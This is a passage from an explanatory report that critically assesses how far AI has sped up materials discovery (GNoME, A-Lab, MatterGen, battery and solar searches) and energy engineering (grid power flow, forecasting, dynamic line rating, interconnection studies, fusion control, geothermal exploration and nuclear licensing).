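Google DeepMind's GNoME, announced in November 2023, made this kind of search famous. *Millions of new materials discovered with deep learning* (Merchant and Cubuk, 2023) reported that it had found 2.2 million new crystals, 380,000 of them stable. Repeated rounds of DFT and retraining raised the share of crystals rated stable by the network that passed the DFT check from less than one in ten to more than eight in ten. The network had trained on crystals of up to four elements but could also predict crystals of five and six, which Axios' *An AI boost for developing new materials* (2023) reported were hard for human scientists to find.

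Google called the result equivalent to nearly 800 years of knowledge, according to 404 Media's *Is Google's AI Actually Discovering 'Millions of New Materials?'*. Two materials chemists at the University of California, Santa Barbara, disagreed. Cheetham and Seshadri's *Artificial Intelligence Driving Materials Discovery?* (2024) found "scant evidence" of compounds that were at once novel, believable and useful.

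Ten entries picked at random from GNoME's list of 384,870 stable crystals all had close relatives in the standard database of known crystals. Usually the only difference was that GNoME had put similar elements in separate positions where a real crystal would mix them. For example, one entry gave terbium and samarium separate positions, though the two are so alike that chemists would expect them to mix.

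The symmetry of the crystals in GNoME's list suggests the same problem throughout. Putting similar elements in separate places makes a crystal less symmetrical. The four most common symmetry types in the list all lack a centre of symmetry, and together they cover about 34% of its entries. Only one of the 24 most common types in the database of known crystals lacks such a centre, and it covers about 1% of entries.

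More than 18,000 entries contained promethium, actinium or protactinium, radioactive elements that exist only in tiny quantities. Another 23,500 or so contained technetium, neptunium or plutonium. These entries make up about 11% of the list and are unlikely to be used in solar panels. Cheetham and Seshadri also objected to the word "materials", which they reserve for compounds that do something useful. Even the lithium conductors that DeepMind had highlighted for batteries contained elements that tend to break down at battery voltages.

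DeepMind's best answer is that chemists have made some of the crystals. Aykol (2024), a DeepMind researcher, counted 736 in a talk to the semiconductor industry and pointed to a group that had used GNoME's predictions to guide the synthesis of new chlorides. These crystals show that the network can be right about crystals it had not trained on, but they are about 0.2% of the list and not a random sample, so they don't show how often it is right. Cheetham and Seshadri thought the approach sound, but wanted somebody to compare the predictions with known chemistry before announcing them.

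### The A-Lab and an ancient pigment

The A-Lab, a robot laboratory at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory in California, set out to make materials predicted in this way. Its robots mix powders, heat them and measure the product with X-rays. Software then compares the X-ray pattern with the predicted one and changes the recipe if they don't match. *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of novel materials* (Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues, 2023) reported that the A-Lab made 41 of its 58 target compounds in 17 days.

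A few months later, Leeman, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis*, argued that it had made no new materials at all. They went through the compounds one by one and found at least one serious problem in 35 of the 36 that they counted as claimed full successes. Some had several:

- In 24 cases, nothing showed that the elements sat in the predicted order, and chemists already knew a disordered version.
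- In 18, the model fitted the X-ray data too poorly to prove anything.
- In eight, the A-Lab team had swapped the predicted structure for another one when checking the fit.
- Three compounds were already in the standard database.

Five of the products belonged to the same family as Naples yellow, a lead pigment that the ancient Egyptians used. Leeman and colleagues also thought the A-Lab's standard for success was too low. The lab counted any sample that was more than half target compound, while chemists normally want a nearly pure one before they announce a discovery.

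In their *Author Correction*, Szymanski and colleagues replied that they had meant "new to the prediction platform, not necessarily new to science". They checked the X-ray patterns by hand and confirmed 36 of 40 successes; the other four were inconclusive. They also dropped one compound that had been in the training data by mistake. The corrected paper no longer has "novel" in its title.

The critics are therefore mostly right about novelty. But the laboratory made about two target compounds a day with hardly any human help, though that count includes disordered versions. A battery company that wanted to try 200 variations on a known electrode could use such a machine even if the machine never discovered anything new.

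### Fewer predictions, closer to a battery

In 2024 Microsoft and the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, an American government laboratory, published the results of a narrower search for a solid electrolyte, the part of a battery that lets lithium ions through but blocks electrons. Today's liquid electrolytes can catch fire, and a good solid one might also let batteries store more energy.

The team started with 32.5 million candidates. Neural networks cut these to about half a million that looked stable and then to about 800 with promising properties. Slower physics simulations and checks on cost and availability narrowed these to 23. Chemists already knew five of those, so 18 were new. The AI part took about 80 hours.

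The researchers then made a few of the candidates, which replace some of the lithium with sodium, and built a small working battery. They estimated that such an electrolyte could cut lithium use by up to 70%, though it conducted ions less well than similar materials with more lithium. The whole project took less than nine months, which is fast for the field, but the electrolyte still had to be made on a pilot line and tested over thousands of charging cycles.

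Microsoft's MatterGen, described in *Nature* in January 2025, is an AI model that generates crystal structures from a user's choice of elements, symmetry or properties such as hardness. Microsoft trained it on about 600,000 stable structures. In its main laboratory test, the team asked for a crystal with a bulk modulus (resistance to squeezing) of 200 gigapascals. MatterGen generated a compound of tantalum, chromium and oxygen, which chemists in Shenzhen made and measured at 169 gigapascals, about 15% below the target.

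That is an impressive result for a machine that works from a specification. But *Experimental Evaluation of High-Throughput Structure Predictions* (Di Gianluca, Grossmann and colleagues, 2026) reports that tantalum and chromium mixed at random in the sample, and that chemists had already made this disordered form in 1971.

### Thirty-four predictions in a furnace

Di Gianluca and colleagues, a physics group at the University of Florida, ran a fairer test than any of the companies had. They took 34 compounds that three large databases listed as stable or nearly stable, melted the ingredients together with an electric arc and examined the results with X-rays. Eight of the 34 formed an ordered crystal at the right composition. Three of those eight had already appeared in older papers that the databases had missed, and another three were completely new.

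Most of the failures were ones a chemist would expect from the calculations. Ten samples formed a disordered version of the predicted material, and eleven separated into several other substances. Of the 31 compounds that appeared in more than one database, 14 were listed as stable in one and unstable in another.

The group also collected earlier tests by others, which gave very different results:

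| Who made the compounds | Attempted | Formed | New to science |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gautier and colleagues | 16 | 15 | 15 |
| Narayan and colleagues | 15 | 0 | 0 |
| A-Lab, after correction | 57 | 36, including disordered versions | None, according to Leeman and colleagues |
| Prein and colleagues | 16 | 7 | 1 |
| Di Gianluca and colleagues | 34 | 8 | 3 |

Gautier's group did so well partly because it stayed within one well-understood family of compounds and partly because it chose compounds with large stability margins. Its six purest products lay at least 130 meV per atom below the alternatives, about five times the typical margin of the compounds that formed in Florida.

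Di Gianluca and colleagues found a simple filter that would have raised their synthesis success rate from 24% to 73%. It selects targets with a low predicted chance of disorder, a positive stability margin and no sign that the crystal's own vibrations would make it unstable. Eleven of their 34 targets met all three criteria, and eight of those formed, while none of the other 23 did. The group chose the filter after seeing the results, so it will probably do somewhat worse on new compounds.

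This is the most useful evidence so far on whether AI can cut the number of experiments. About three in four raw predictions from the databases failed, but two other checks and a neural network that predicts disorder from the formula alone removed most of the failures using almost no resources. The three new compounds are unlikely to help with energy because they all contain platinum, which is expensive, but nobody picked them for that purpose.

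### The productivity study that MIT disowned

A study that seemed for a few months to have measured AI's effect on materials research directly used data that MIT says cannot be trusted. Aidan Toner-Rodgers, an economics PhD student at MIT, posted the paper in November 2024. It reported that, at an American company with more than 1,000 researchers, teams with an AI tool discovered 44% more materials, filed 39% more patents and produced 17% more product innovations, according to The Decoder's *MIT says a high profile AI productivity study used data that cannot be trusted*.

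Economists had wanted this kind of evidence, and the paper spread quickly. Stanford's *Instances of Scientific Misconduct* traces its spread through the major newspapers to the European Central Bank and the Congressional Research Service. Two prominent MIT economists, Daron Acemoglu and David Autor, had encouraged the work. They told the *Wall Street Journal* that in January 2025 a computer scientist with experience in materials science asked them how the technology worked, and how a laboratory he had never heard of could have made such gains.

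Acemoglu and Autor took their concerns to MIT, which held a confidential review. In May 2025, in *Assuring an accurate research record*, MIT announced that it had "no confidence in the provenance, reliability or validity of the data" and asked for the paper to be withdrawn. The student had left by then. Student privacy law kept the review's findings secret, so the public doesn't know exactly what went wrong, but the 44% figure is not reliable evidence.

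Nothing of similar scope has replaced it. Hao, Xu and colleagues (2026) examined about 41 million papers across the natural sciences and found that scientists who use AI publish around three times as many papers as those who don't. However, productive scientists may simply be quicker to adopt new tools, and publishing more papers doesn't necessarily mean discovering more materials. They also found that AI-assisted research covers a slightly narrower range of topics, which fits the tendency to use AI on questions that already have plenty of data.

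General AI assistants probably also save time on less visible work. The Florida group used several versions of Anthropic's Claude to write analysis code, fit its X-ray data and search the literature. Nobody has published a careful estimate of how much faster this makes a materials laboratory.

### How much faster is a self-driving laboratory?

The best measurements come from self-driving laboratories, and they concern a narrower question: how many experiments does it take to find a good result? Adesiji, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Self-Driving Labs*, gathered 63 comparisons from 42 studies. They define

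acceleration factor = experiments the reference method needs ÷ experiments the algorithm needs

The median was 6, with a range from 1.3 to 100.

The reference method is usually random guessing, which is easy to analyse. If each random experiment has a 1% chance of landing among the best 1% of recipes, the chance of missing them n times in a row is 0.99ⁿ, which falls to one half after 69 experiments. A laboratory with the median acceleration factor would need about 12. Saving 57 experiments matters a lot when each one takes a week, but chemists don't choose experiments at random, so this comparison doesn't show how much time they would save.

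Few studies compare algorithms with people, and the gains in those are smaller. In one simulated test with a single setting to adjust, experts needed 13 or 14 trials to find the best temperature for making a material, while the algorithm needed ten, a 1.3-fold gain. A harder test, with ten settings, compared an algorithm with 50 expert chemists at improving the yield of a chemical reaction. The chemists did better over the first five experiments, but by the fifteenth the algorithm was ahead on average. It also found the best recipe, which none of the chemists did.

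The battery cell in the earlier example takes four years of thinking and six year-long rounds of testing. If AI does the thinking ten times faster and reduces rounds of testing by the same factor as experiments, a factor of 1.3 cuts the six rounds to 4.6, and the cell takes five years instead of ten. At a factor of 6, it takes 1.4 years. The savings in real laboratories probably lie between these two factors, closer to 1.3 for simple problems and 6 for complicated ones.

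AI can sometimes shorten a single test as well. In 2020, researchers at Stanford, MIT and the Toyota Research Institute looked for the best way to fast-charge a battery without wearing it out, using a model trained to predict a cell's lifespan from its first 100 cycles. This let them choose among 224 charging methods in 16 days, instead of the more than 500 days needed to test every cell to failure. The result partly answers the objection that batteries age at their own speed. But the model had learned from many cells of the same type already tested to failure, and no such data exist for a new chemistry.

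Speed also depends on what the robots can handle. *Generative design of inorganic materials* (2026), a review, describes practical use at scale as an open challenge and lists high-temperature synthesis and multi-step processes among the difficulties. Many battery and magnet materials need both. Liquids are easier for robots to handle. The Rainbow laboratory's four robotic modules carried out 3,648 syntheses of perovskite nanocrystals, tiny light-emitting particles, and then scaled the process up thirtyfold, according to *Embodied AI for Scientific Discovery* (2026).

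### Which results are closest to a product

Some of the best evidence comes from batteries. In 2025, researchers at the University of Chicago and Argonne National Laboratory used an AI model to look for solvents for lithium-metal batteries, which could hold more energy than today's cells. They started with only 58 measurements and a list of a million possible solvents. In each round the model suggested about ten, and the team tested them in real cells and fed the results back to the model. After seven rounds they had four solvents that performed about as well as the best existing ones.

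The team trained the model on data from working cells instead of calculations, which avoids most of the problems with DFT. But the search aimed only at how well a cell held its charge, and a battery company would also want to know about safety, cost and behaviour in the cold. The four electrolytes matched the best existing ones but did not beat them, though the team reached that level after testing only about 70 candidates.

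Screening alone gives much longer and less certain lists of candidates. The IEA reports that Swedish scientists screened 45 million molecules for use in battery cathodes and found nearly 4,600 promising ones, far more than any group could test properly.

The strongest result for solar cells is a new molecule for the layer that carries positive charge out of perovskite cells. A German-led team reported in December 2024 that it had made and tested about 150 candidates from a virtual library of a million molecules. The best raised a cell's efficiency by about two percentage points, to 26.2%. That is a large gain in a field where companies compete over tenths of a point, and the layer would fit into an existing design. But the cell was a small laboratory device, and perovskites' main weakness is that they degrade outdoors.

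Researchers working on hydrogen and fuel-cell catalysts usually try to use less platinum or palladium. CRESt, a robotic system at MIT, tried more than 900 mixtures and ran 3,500 electrical tests in three months, its developers reported in 2025. It found an eight-element catalyst that gave 9.3 times as much power per dollar as pure palladium. The team ran the catalyst in a working fuel cell that uses formate, a salt, as fuel. Few companies make formate fuel cells, so the method may matter more than the catalyst, because other laboratories could apply it to the electrolysers that make hydrogen.

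Magnets for electric motors and wind turbines usually contain neodymium, a rare-earth metal that comes mainly from China. In 2024 the British company Materials Nexus announced a magnet without rare earths that its AI had helped it design in three months. In 2025 researchers at the University of New Hampshire used language models to extract data on about 67,000 magnetic compounds from published papers, and identified 25 previously unrecognised ones that should stay magnetic at high temperatures. A good motor magnet must also keep its magnetism in a strong opposing field. This ability depends on the arrangement of tiny grains within the metal as well as on the compound, so most of the work of turning the 25 compounds into motor magnets has yet to be done.

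Progress on carbon capture is the hardest to assess. A search involving Meta suggested more than 100 materials that might pull carbon dioxide out of the air, but *Nature* reported in 2025 that the suggestions had drawn criticism similar to Cheetham's of GNoME. The critics included Berend Smit, a computational chemist at the Swiss Federal Institute of Technology in Lausanne. Smit and Garcia (2026) argue in *The data-only illusion in materials discovery* that data in the field are too scarce, and synthesis too complicated, for AI to succeed without deep chemical knowledge. Capturing carbon dioxide from air is also difficult because air is only about 0.04% carbon dioxide and usually contains far more water vapour, which tends to take up the same spaces in the material.

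Most of these results have gone no further than a small laboratory device, and some are only lists of candidate materials. That is expected for such recent work, but it means nobody can yet show that a material discovered by AI has reduced emissions.

### Agents, start-ups and governments

The newest development is to give a general AI system the data and tools that specialists use. Pires and colleagues connected Claude Opus 5.5 to their list of reactions and to Alexandria, a database of about 15 million DFT calculations. When they asked it in plain words for a cheap, non-toxic solar absorber that nobody had tried in a cell, it took four minutes and 20 seconds to respond.

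The agent itself rejected the strontium and tin compound because of the disorder problem. It chose a compound of strontium, zinc and phosphorus instead, and wrote a synthesis plan that covered the crucible, the temperatures and the impurities to look for. It also warned that the compound reacts with water and gives off phosphine, a poisonous gas, so any solar cell made from it would need sealing. With web search alone, the same AI proposed a material already discussed in the literature.

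When the researchers asked for a material that could survive air and moisture, the agent designed a compound that was in the database but that it could not find in any paper. It said the band gap was uncertain and recommended a better calculation before any experiment. The team's calculation gave a gap of 0.98 electronvolts, too small for a good solar cell. A backup the agent had suggested looked better at 1.63, though still above the ideal of about 1.34.

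Nobody has yet made either compound to test it, and each example comes from a single run. But a system that can spot a disorder problem, plan a synthesis and flag the least reliable number in its own proposal avoids some of the mistakes for which GNoME and the A-Lab were criticized. Pires and colleagues point out, however, that checking a synthesis often takes weeks. If agents can produce a careful proposal every few minutes, laboratories will need some way to choose among thousands of them.

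Investors are funding that next step. Ekin Dogus Cubuk, who announced GNoME with Amil Merchant and co-wrote the A-Lab paper, left DeepMind and co-founded Periodic Labs with Liam Fedus, a former OpenAI researcher. The company raised $300 million in September 2025 to build automated laboratories and train AI on the results, including those of failed experiments, which scientists rarely publish. That would address the lack of data that Smit and Garcia complain about. One of the company's first goals is a superconductor that works at higher temperatures, which might eventually cut losses in power lines but is much less likely to succeed than a better battery solvent.

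CuspAI, founded in Cambridge, England, in 2024, is closer to climate technology. It designs porous materials to specification, with carbon capture among its first targets, and has worked with Meta. It raised $100 million in September 2025. By then it had announced partnerships but no finished carbon-capture material.

The largest public effort is the US Genesis Mission, which President Trump launched by executive order in November 2025. It directs the Department of Energy to connect its national laboratories' supercomputers, data and robotic laboratories into a single platform for AI research. Those national laboratories include Berkeley and Pacific Northwest, which worked on the A-Lab and the electrolyte search. The mission's stated aim is to double the productivity and impact of American research within a decade, or about 7% growth a year. That is ambitious for a government programme but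 far below the tenfold speed-up that Amodei expects in biology.

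## Can AI speed up grid engineering and power-plant design?

Grid engineers have better equations than researchers predicting new crystals, whose calculations leave out much of what happens in a furnace. They can calculate very accurately how power will flow through a network, but not fast enough to check every situation that might come up. AI is well suited to this problem because a trained model can estimate the answers almost instantly. Power-plant design is a more mixed case. Physicists can simulate a fusion plasma fairly well, but nobody has good data on hot rock a kilometre underground.

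### How operators decide which plants run

The wires of a grid store almost no energy, so supply has to equal demand at every moment. Every few minutes, operators work out which power stations should run, and how hard, by solving a problem known as optimal power flow. They look for the cheapest set of plant outputs for which:

- the power flowing into each point on the network equals the power flowing out;
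- every plant stays within its minimum and maximum output;
- every line and every voltage stays within its limits;
- all this remains true if any single line or plant fails.

Engineers call the last condition N-1 security.

Suppose a city needs 1,000 megawatts (MW). A distant wind farm could supply 900 MW for free, and gas plants near the city charge $50 per megawatt-hour. One transmission line runs directly from the wind farm to the city. A second route passes through another town, over two lines identical to the direct one. Each line can carry 400 MW.

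Operators can't choose which way the power goes. It divides according to how strongly each route resists it, so two thirds takes the direct line and one third goes through the third town. The direct line is full when the wind farm delivers 600 MW, even though the other route is half empty. N-1 security lowers the limit to 400 MW, because if the direct line failed, all the power would go through the third town, and that route can carry only 400 MW. Gas supplies the other 600 MW at a cost of $30,000 an hour, while 500 MW of free wind power is wasted.

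Real grids have thousands of lines, and the flow on each depends on conditions at both ends:

power on a line ≈ (V₁ × V₂ ÷ X) × sin(θ₁ − θ₂)

The power flowing through a line is roughly the product of the voltages at its two ends and the sine of the difference in timing between their voltage waves, divided by the line's reactance (its opposition to alternating current). Because of the sine and the products, a solver has to reach the answer by repeated approximation. It must also allow for line failures, and a grid with 10,000 lines has 10,000 possible single failures and about 50 million possible pairs. Operators usually replace the sine with a straight line, which turns the problem into linear programming, and check the result afterwards. The simplified version ignores voltage, so they leave a safety margin.

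Researchers build a faster approximation much as they do for crystals, by training a neural network on hundreds of thousands of solved cases, here varying the demand and which lines are out of service. Google DeepMind's CANOS model, published in 2024, found solutions within 1% of the lowest possible cost on simulated grids with up to 10,000 nodes, in as little as 33 to 65 milliseconds.

But a prediction within 1% of the cheapest answer can still overload a line. The failures that matter most are also rare, so the training data may contain few of them. "You need guarantees that nothing is going to fail," says Anuradha Annaswamy, who studies control systems at MIT, in *How artificial intelligence can help achieve a clean energy future* (Stauffer, 2025).

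The sensible compromise is to let the fast model pick out the failures that look dangerous and have an ordinary solver check them. *PowerAgentBench-SS* (Mylonas, Foti and colleagues, 2026) tests AI agents on this principle. The agent has to find the 20 worst pairs of line failures out of 1,035 on a small test grid, but it may run the exact calculation only 80 times and gets full credit only for cases it has checked. The researchers worry most about "false-safe" conclusions, in which an agent passes a dangerous grid as secure.

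Faster calculation helps where operators have kept a wider margin than they need because they had no time to check whether a narrower one was safe. It would not change the 400 MW limit in the example, which comes from the lines themselves. Its effect on emissions is therefore real but indirect. Most operators aren't yet using AI this way. In a survey of grid operators in 13 countries, included in the IEA's *Energy and AI* (2025), nearly 70% used AI to plan maintenance and operations and 54% to plan new lines, but only 23% used it in real-time operation, where forecasting was one of the main uses.

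### Forecasting the weather and demand

Many power stations need hours to start, so operators have to predict demand, wind and sunshine a day ahead. They keep reserves to cover likely errors, often gas plants running below full power, which burn more fuel per unit of electricity. If the typical error in a country's wind forecast is 2 gigawatts (GW), an operator that keeps enough reserve to cover three times that needs 6 GW. A forecast with 20% smaller errors would cut the reserve to 4.8 GW, and 1.2 GW of gas plants could switch off.

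AI has moved furthest from simulation into daily use in forecasting. The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts, whose predictions many grid operators rely on, began running its own AI model alongside its physics-based one in February 2025 and reported gains of up to 20% on some measures. The AI model also uses about a thousandth of the energy per forecast, so forecasters can run it many times to see how uncertain the weather is.

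In the best-known result for wind power, DeepMind reported in 2019 that its forecasts, made 36 hours ahead, had raised the value of Google's wind power in the central United States by roughly 20%. That gain was relative to making no advance delivery commitments to the grid, so a wind farm that already used an ordinary forecast would have gained less.

The IEA estimates that if operators worldwide wasted one percentage point less of their wind and solar power in 2035, carbon dioxide emissions would fall by about 120 million tonnes. That is 0.3% of today's fossil emissions. Better forecasting alone could not achieve this whole reduction, because even a perfect forecast doesn't help when transmission lines are full.

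Demand is easier to predict than wind. Operators of large grids can usually forecast it a day ahead to within a few per cent, which leaves AI less to improve. AI is also making their job harder. The IEA's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly* reports that power demand at data centres built for AI repeatedly swings by more than half of their rated capacity within a second.

### Line limits that follow the weather

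Heat sets the limit on many power lines. A wire that gets too hot sags towards the ground and may suffer permanent damage. Its temperature settles where

current² × resistance + heat from the sun = heat carried off by the air + heat radiated away

Grid companies have traditionally set a fixed current limit for each line by assuming a hot, sunny day with almost no wind, perhaps 0.6 metres per second. At 1.5 metres per second, the air carries off roughly 65% more heat. Because heating grows with the square of the current, the wire can carry about a quarter more current. Dynamic line rating adjusts the limit to the actual weather. It works especially well near wind farms, since the wind that turns the turbines also cools the wires.

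According to the IEA, lines can typically carry 20% to 30% more than their fixed limit for about 90% of the year. In the example above, raising all three limits by 20% would let the city use another 80 MW of wind and save $4,000 an hour. The IEA also warns that conditions are occasionally worse than the fixed limit allows for, and companies that never measure their lines would not notice this.

These are some of the best field results on this subject. PPL Electric Utilities in Pennsylvania saved $65 million in one year by avoiding congestion on a single line. Arva, a Norwegian grid company, saved €30 million by connecting a wind farm without upgrading a line. The equipment typically costs a few hundred thousand dollars per line.

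Neither saving needed much AI. Sensors and the heat equation are enough to calculate a line's limit at a given moment. A trained model helps operators predict tomorrow's limit, plan around it, and choose between using the extra capacity and other options. PJM Interconnection, which runs the grid for 67 million people in 13 American states and Washington, DC, has used dynamic ratings since 2022. PJM (2026) told the Department of Energy that in March 2026 it became the first American regional operator to adjust limits every hour for air temperature under a new federal rule. This adjustment is simpler than dynamic rating and ignores the wind.

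### The IEA's 175 gigawatts and $110 billion

According to the IEA's web overview *Artificial intelligence*, wide adoption of existing AI applications could save the electricity sector up to $110 billion a year and free up 175 GW of transmission capacity. Both figures appear often in arguments for AI and need explanation.

The 175 GW comes from dynamic line rating. The IEA's full report gives a range of 115 to 175 GW of untapped capacity and says the technology "does not necessarily rely on AI". On its website, the agency therefore credits AI with capacity that grid companies could mostly release without it. The IEA gives individual examples of how much grid companies already use the technology, but no worldwide total. The French grid operator thinks equipping 20 of its lines would bring the greatest benefit.

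The IEA estimates that new lines with the same capacity would cost $35 billion to $52 billion. The world spends around $400 billion a year on grids, so even the high estimate is less than two months of that spending. The main attraction of sensors is speed, because a company can fit them in months, while a new line can take a decade.

The IEA estimates that AI could save $110 billion by 2035 in running power stations, not power lines. The estimate has three parts, which add up to roughly that figure.

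| Source of saving | Up to, per year | What the IEA assumes | Likely effect on emissions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheaper operation and maintenance | $40 billion | 10% lower costs at all power plants | Small |
| Less fuel | $40 billion | Coal and gas plants make 6% to 8% more electricity from the same fuel | 0.85 GtCO2 lower |
| Longer plant life | $35 billion | 435 GW of plants close four years later than planned | Higher where the plants burn fossil fuel |

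The maintenance figure looks too high given the agency's own assumptions. The agency treats 80% of the costs as fixed and 20% as variable, and expects AI to cut fixed costs by 5% and variable costs by 10%. The combined cut would be 6%, not 10%, which would lower the $40 billion estimate to about $24 billion.

The last row matters more for the climate because the plants that would stay open include 170 GW of coal and 60 GW of gas. If the coal plants ran half the time, they would emit about 0.7 GtCO2 a year. That would cancel most of the saving from better fuel efficiency if clean plants would otherwise have replaced them. The IEA argues that running an old plant a little longer can avoid building a new fossil plant that would last for decades, which may be right in countries where demand is growing fast. But efficient coal plants are also cheaper to run, so they may run more.

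The IEA also assumes that companies overcome many of the barriers to adopting these tools. The two headline numbers represent a cheap way to get more out of existing lines with little AI, and savings that go largely to the owners of coal and gas plants.

### Studying a plant before it connects

The developer of a new power station must join an interconnection queue, the list of projects waiting for permission to connect to the grid, and the grid operator must check whether the plant would overload anything. Engineers add the plant to a model of the network and simulate normal conditions, each possible failure, short circuits and sudden disturbances. If the plant would push any part of the network past its limit, they design an upgrade and work out who pays. When a project drops out, the results for neighbouring projects may change, and engineers have to repeat some of the work. Mohamed Shamseldein's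 *Grid-Mind* (2026) describes this assessment as still predominantly manual.

PJM announced in April 2025 that it would work with Google and Tapestry, a project of Google's parent company Alphabet, to connect new power plants to its grid faster. Page Crahan, who runs Tapestry, told reporters at the time that AI would manage the entire queue and process for the first time, according to Power Magazine. A year later, PJM uses AI for a much narrower task. Tapestry's HyperQ reads applications and points out the sections that staff need to check. Crahan says reviewers look for things such as proof that the developer controls the land, evidence of financing and a handwritten signature. An article in Latitude Media, which Google paid for, says HyperQ gets through applications of up to 6,000 pages in minutes, when such checks normally take weeks.

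Nobody has yet published how this affects the whole process. PJM (2026) said in April that it expected shorter study times and would evaluate the tool during the current round of applications. The schedule for that round gives a rough idea of how much the tool could matter. PJM Inside Lines' *Over 600 Projects Enter Phase 1 of PJM's New Interconnection Process* (2026) reports that the application window closed on 27 April with 811 projects and that the first phase of studies began on 28 September with 617. So the five months in between included far more than reading applications, and the studies should then take one to two years.

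In November PJM asked federal regulators to approve a plan that would cut the projected interconnection time from two years to one. According to PJM Inside Lines' *PJM Plan Would Cut Interconnection Process Time in Half* (2026), the saving would come from changing the rules to study power plants and large customers together, drop duplicate steps and ask developers for money earlier. AI may help PJM keep to the new timetable, but the announcement doesn't attribute the saving to AI.

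Engineers at MISO, the grid operator for much of the American Midwest, spent nearly two years studying a large group of projects. Software from Pearl Street Technologies reproduced the study in 10 days with largely similar results, according to a federal energy commissioner's letter quoted by pv magazine USA (2025) and Utility Dive.

The comparison exaggerates the time the software saves. The two years of a connection study include waiting for data, negotiating over upgrades and starting again when projects withdraw, whereas the software reran a finished study whose inputs were known. The software also grew out of a method for solving grid equations that researchers developed at Carnegie Mellon University, and is not essentially a trained model. The test is therefore weak evidence about AI, though it is good evidence that automation can remove most of the calculating time.

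Even with a perfect study, a project only gets permission to connect to the grid. PJM has 49 GW of approved projects, but many are held up by state permits or equipment shortages, or their developers aren't building them.

### Holding a fusion plasma in place

Fusion power would come from joining light atoms, as the sun does. The leading design, the tokamak, is a ring-shaped machine whose magnets hold a plasma, a gas so hot that electrons have separated from their nuclei. The plasma drifts and wobbles, and if it touches the wall it cools at once and may damage the machine. Engineers traditionally write separate controllers for the plasma's position, current and shape, and must redo much of that work for each new shape.

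In 2022 DeepMind and the Swiss Plasma Center in Lausanne replaced the separate controllers that usually manage the plasma in a tokamak with a single neural network. The network took in about 90 measurements and set the voltages of 19 magnetic coils 10,000 times a second. The team trained it entirely in a simulator by reinforcement learning, a method of trial and error with rewards, and it then worked on the real tokamak without further training. It held the plasma in several shapes, and in one experiment it kept two separate plasmas in the vessel at once.

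Each plasma in that machine lasts a few seconds at most. DeepMind acknowledged in a follow-up paper that its first version had been less accurate than conventional control. An improved version cut shape errors by up to 65% in simulation and trained at least three times faster, and tests on the tokamak supported the simulated results. In 2024, Princeton researchers reported that their model had predicted a common instability up to 300 milliseconds ahead at the DIII-D tokamak in San Diego, which gave the control system time to avoid it.

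In October 2025, DeepMind announced a partnership with Commonwealth Fusion Systems, an MIT spinout. Commonwealth is building a tokamak called SPARC in Massachusetts, which should be the first to get more power out of the plasma than its heating system puts in. The partners use TORAX, DeepMind's fast plasma simulator, to test ways of running SPARC before it is built. They also want to train a controller that spreads the escaping heat over the wall so that no part of the wall melts.

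Commonwealth installed the first of SPARC's 18 main magnets around the start of 2026 and expected its first plasma in 2027. The partnership's work on SPARC has therefore been in simulation, which can show that a control strategy should work but not that it does. Starting early is still worthwhile because researchers can make mistakes in simulation that could damage the real machine and delay it by months.

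AI has sped up the design of plasma controllers and may shorten the time physicists need to learn to operate a new fusion machine. The builders still have to assemble the magnets, show that the machine produces net energy, find wall materials that survive years of bombardment, and make tritium, the scarce form of hydrogen that the plants will burn, on a scale nobody has attempted. Commonwealth's first power plant, planned for Virginia in the early 2030s, would generate about 400 MW. Running 90% of the time, it would make roughly one ten-thousandth of the world's electricity. Fusion can't do much to cut emissions before 2040, even if the AI work goes perfectly.

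### Finding hot rock

Geothermal plants run on hot underground water. Developers long ago found most of the easiest sites, which have hot springs or steam vents, but many others show no sign at the surface. The US Geological Survey estimated in 2008 that undiscovered sites in the western United States could support about 30 GW of power stations, enough to generate around 5% of the country's electricity.

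Zanskar, a Utah company, trains models on maps of faults, gravity, magnetism, underground temperature and past wells to predict where hidden geothermal sites are. In late 2025 it announced that drilling had confirmed one in Nevada, which it named Big Blind. The wells reached porous rock at about 120°C some 800 metres down. Zanskar called it the industry's first discovery of a commercially promising hidden site in the United States in more than 30 years. The company also bought a struggling geothermal plant in New Mexico and revived it with a new well that its models helped place.

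Drilling is better evidence than a simulation because it directly tests whether a site has hot water. But the number of failed wells is missing. Finding hot water at two of two sites is stronger evidence than finding it at two of ten, and a private company has no duty to publish its dry wells.

Using AI to choose better drilling sites reduces the total cost of a geothermal plant only slightly. In an invented example with realistic proportions, drilling a prospect costs $6 million and one in four succeeds, so each discovery costs $24 million. If AI raises the odds to one in two, a discovery costs $12 million. But a 30 MW plant might need another $180 million for production wells, turbines and a power line, so the total falls by only about 6%. The larger benefit may be in financing, because banks rarely lend for wells that might be dry, and developers have to fund exploration with more expensive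 money from investors.

Big Blind still needs more wells, a long test of how much water it can supply, permits, a grid connection and a power station. AI has shortened the search, and because nobody had been looking very hard, a modest improvement in the odds of finding a site could bring back explorers who had given up.

### Reactor paperwork

A company that wants to build a nuclear reactor has to convince a regulator that the reactor is safe, which takes a lot of writing. NuScale, an American developer of small reactors, spent more than $500 million and about two million hours of work on its application for design approval. Much of such an application compiles existing analyses, standards and earlier filings, a task language models do well.

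In July 2025 Microsoft and the Idaho National Laboratory announced an AI tool that gathers the material and drafts the engineering and safety reports for a nuclear licence, for engineers to check and correct. The Californian nuclear plant Diablo Canyon has used AI software from the start-up Atomic Canyon to search its own records since late 2024. No reactor has yet gone from an AI-drafted application to producing power, so the effect on the full timetable is unknown.

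Critics doubt that faster drafting is a clear gain. Heidy Khlaaf, a safety engineer at the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the AI industry, argues that licensing is a process rather than a set of documents. Engineers find hazards while working out how to explain why a design is safe, and they may skip that thinking if a model writes the explanation. This objection is strong for the safety case but weak for the thousands of pages that describe the site, list the standards or repeat an earlier filing. Developers could use AI for those pages and have people write the safety case.

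The owners of the Vogtle plant in Georgia applied for a licence for America's two most recent large reactors in March 2008 and received it in February 2012. The second reactor entered service in April 2024. Halving the licensing period would have saved two of the sixteen years from application to operation. Most of the delay came from unfinished designs, badly made parts and the bankruptcy of the main contractor. AI might have helped with the designs, since builders make fewer mistakes with complete and consistent drawings. It would not have helped NuScale's first project, in Idaho. The company won approval for its design, but the project collapsed in November 2023 after the expected price of power rose from $58 to $89 per megawatt-hour.

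### What general agents did in 2026

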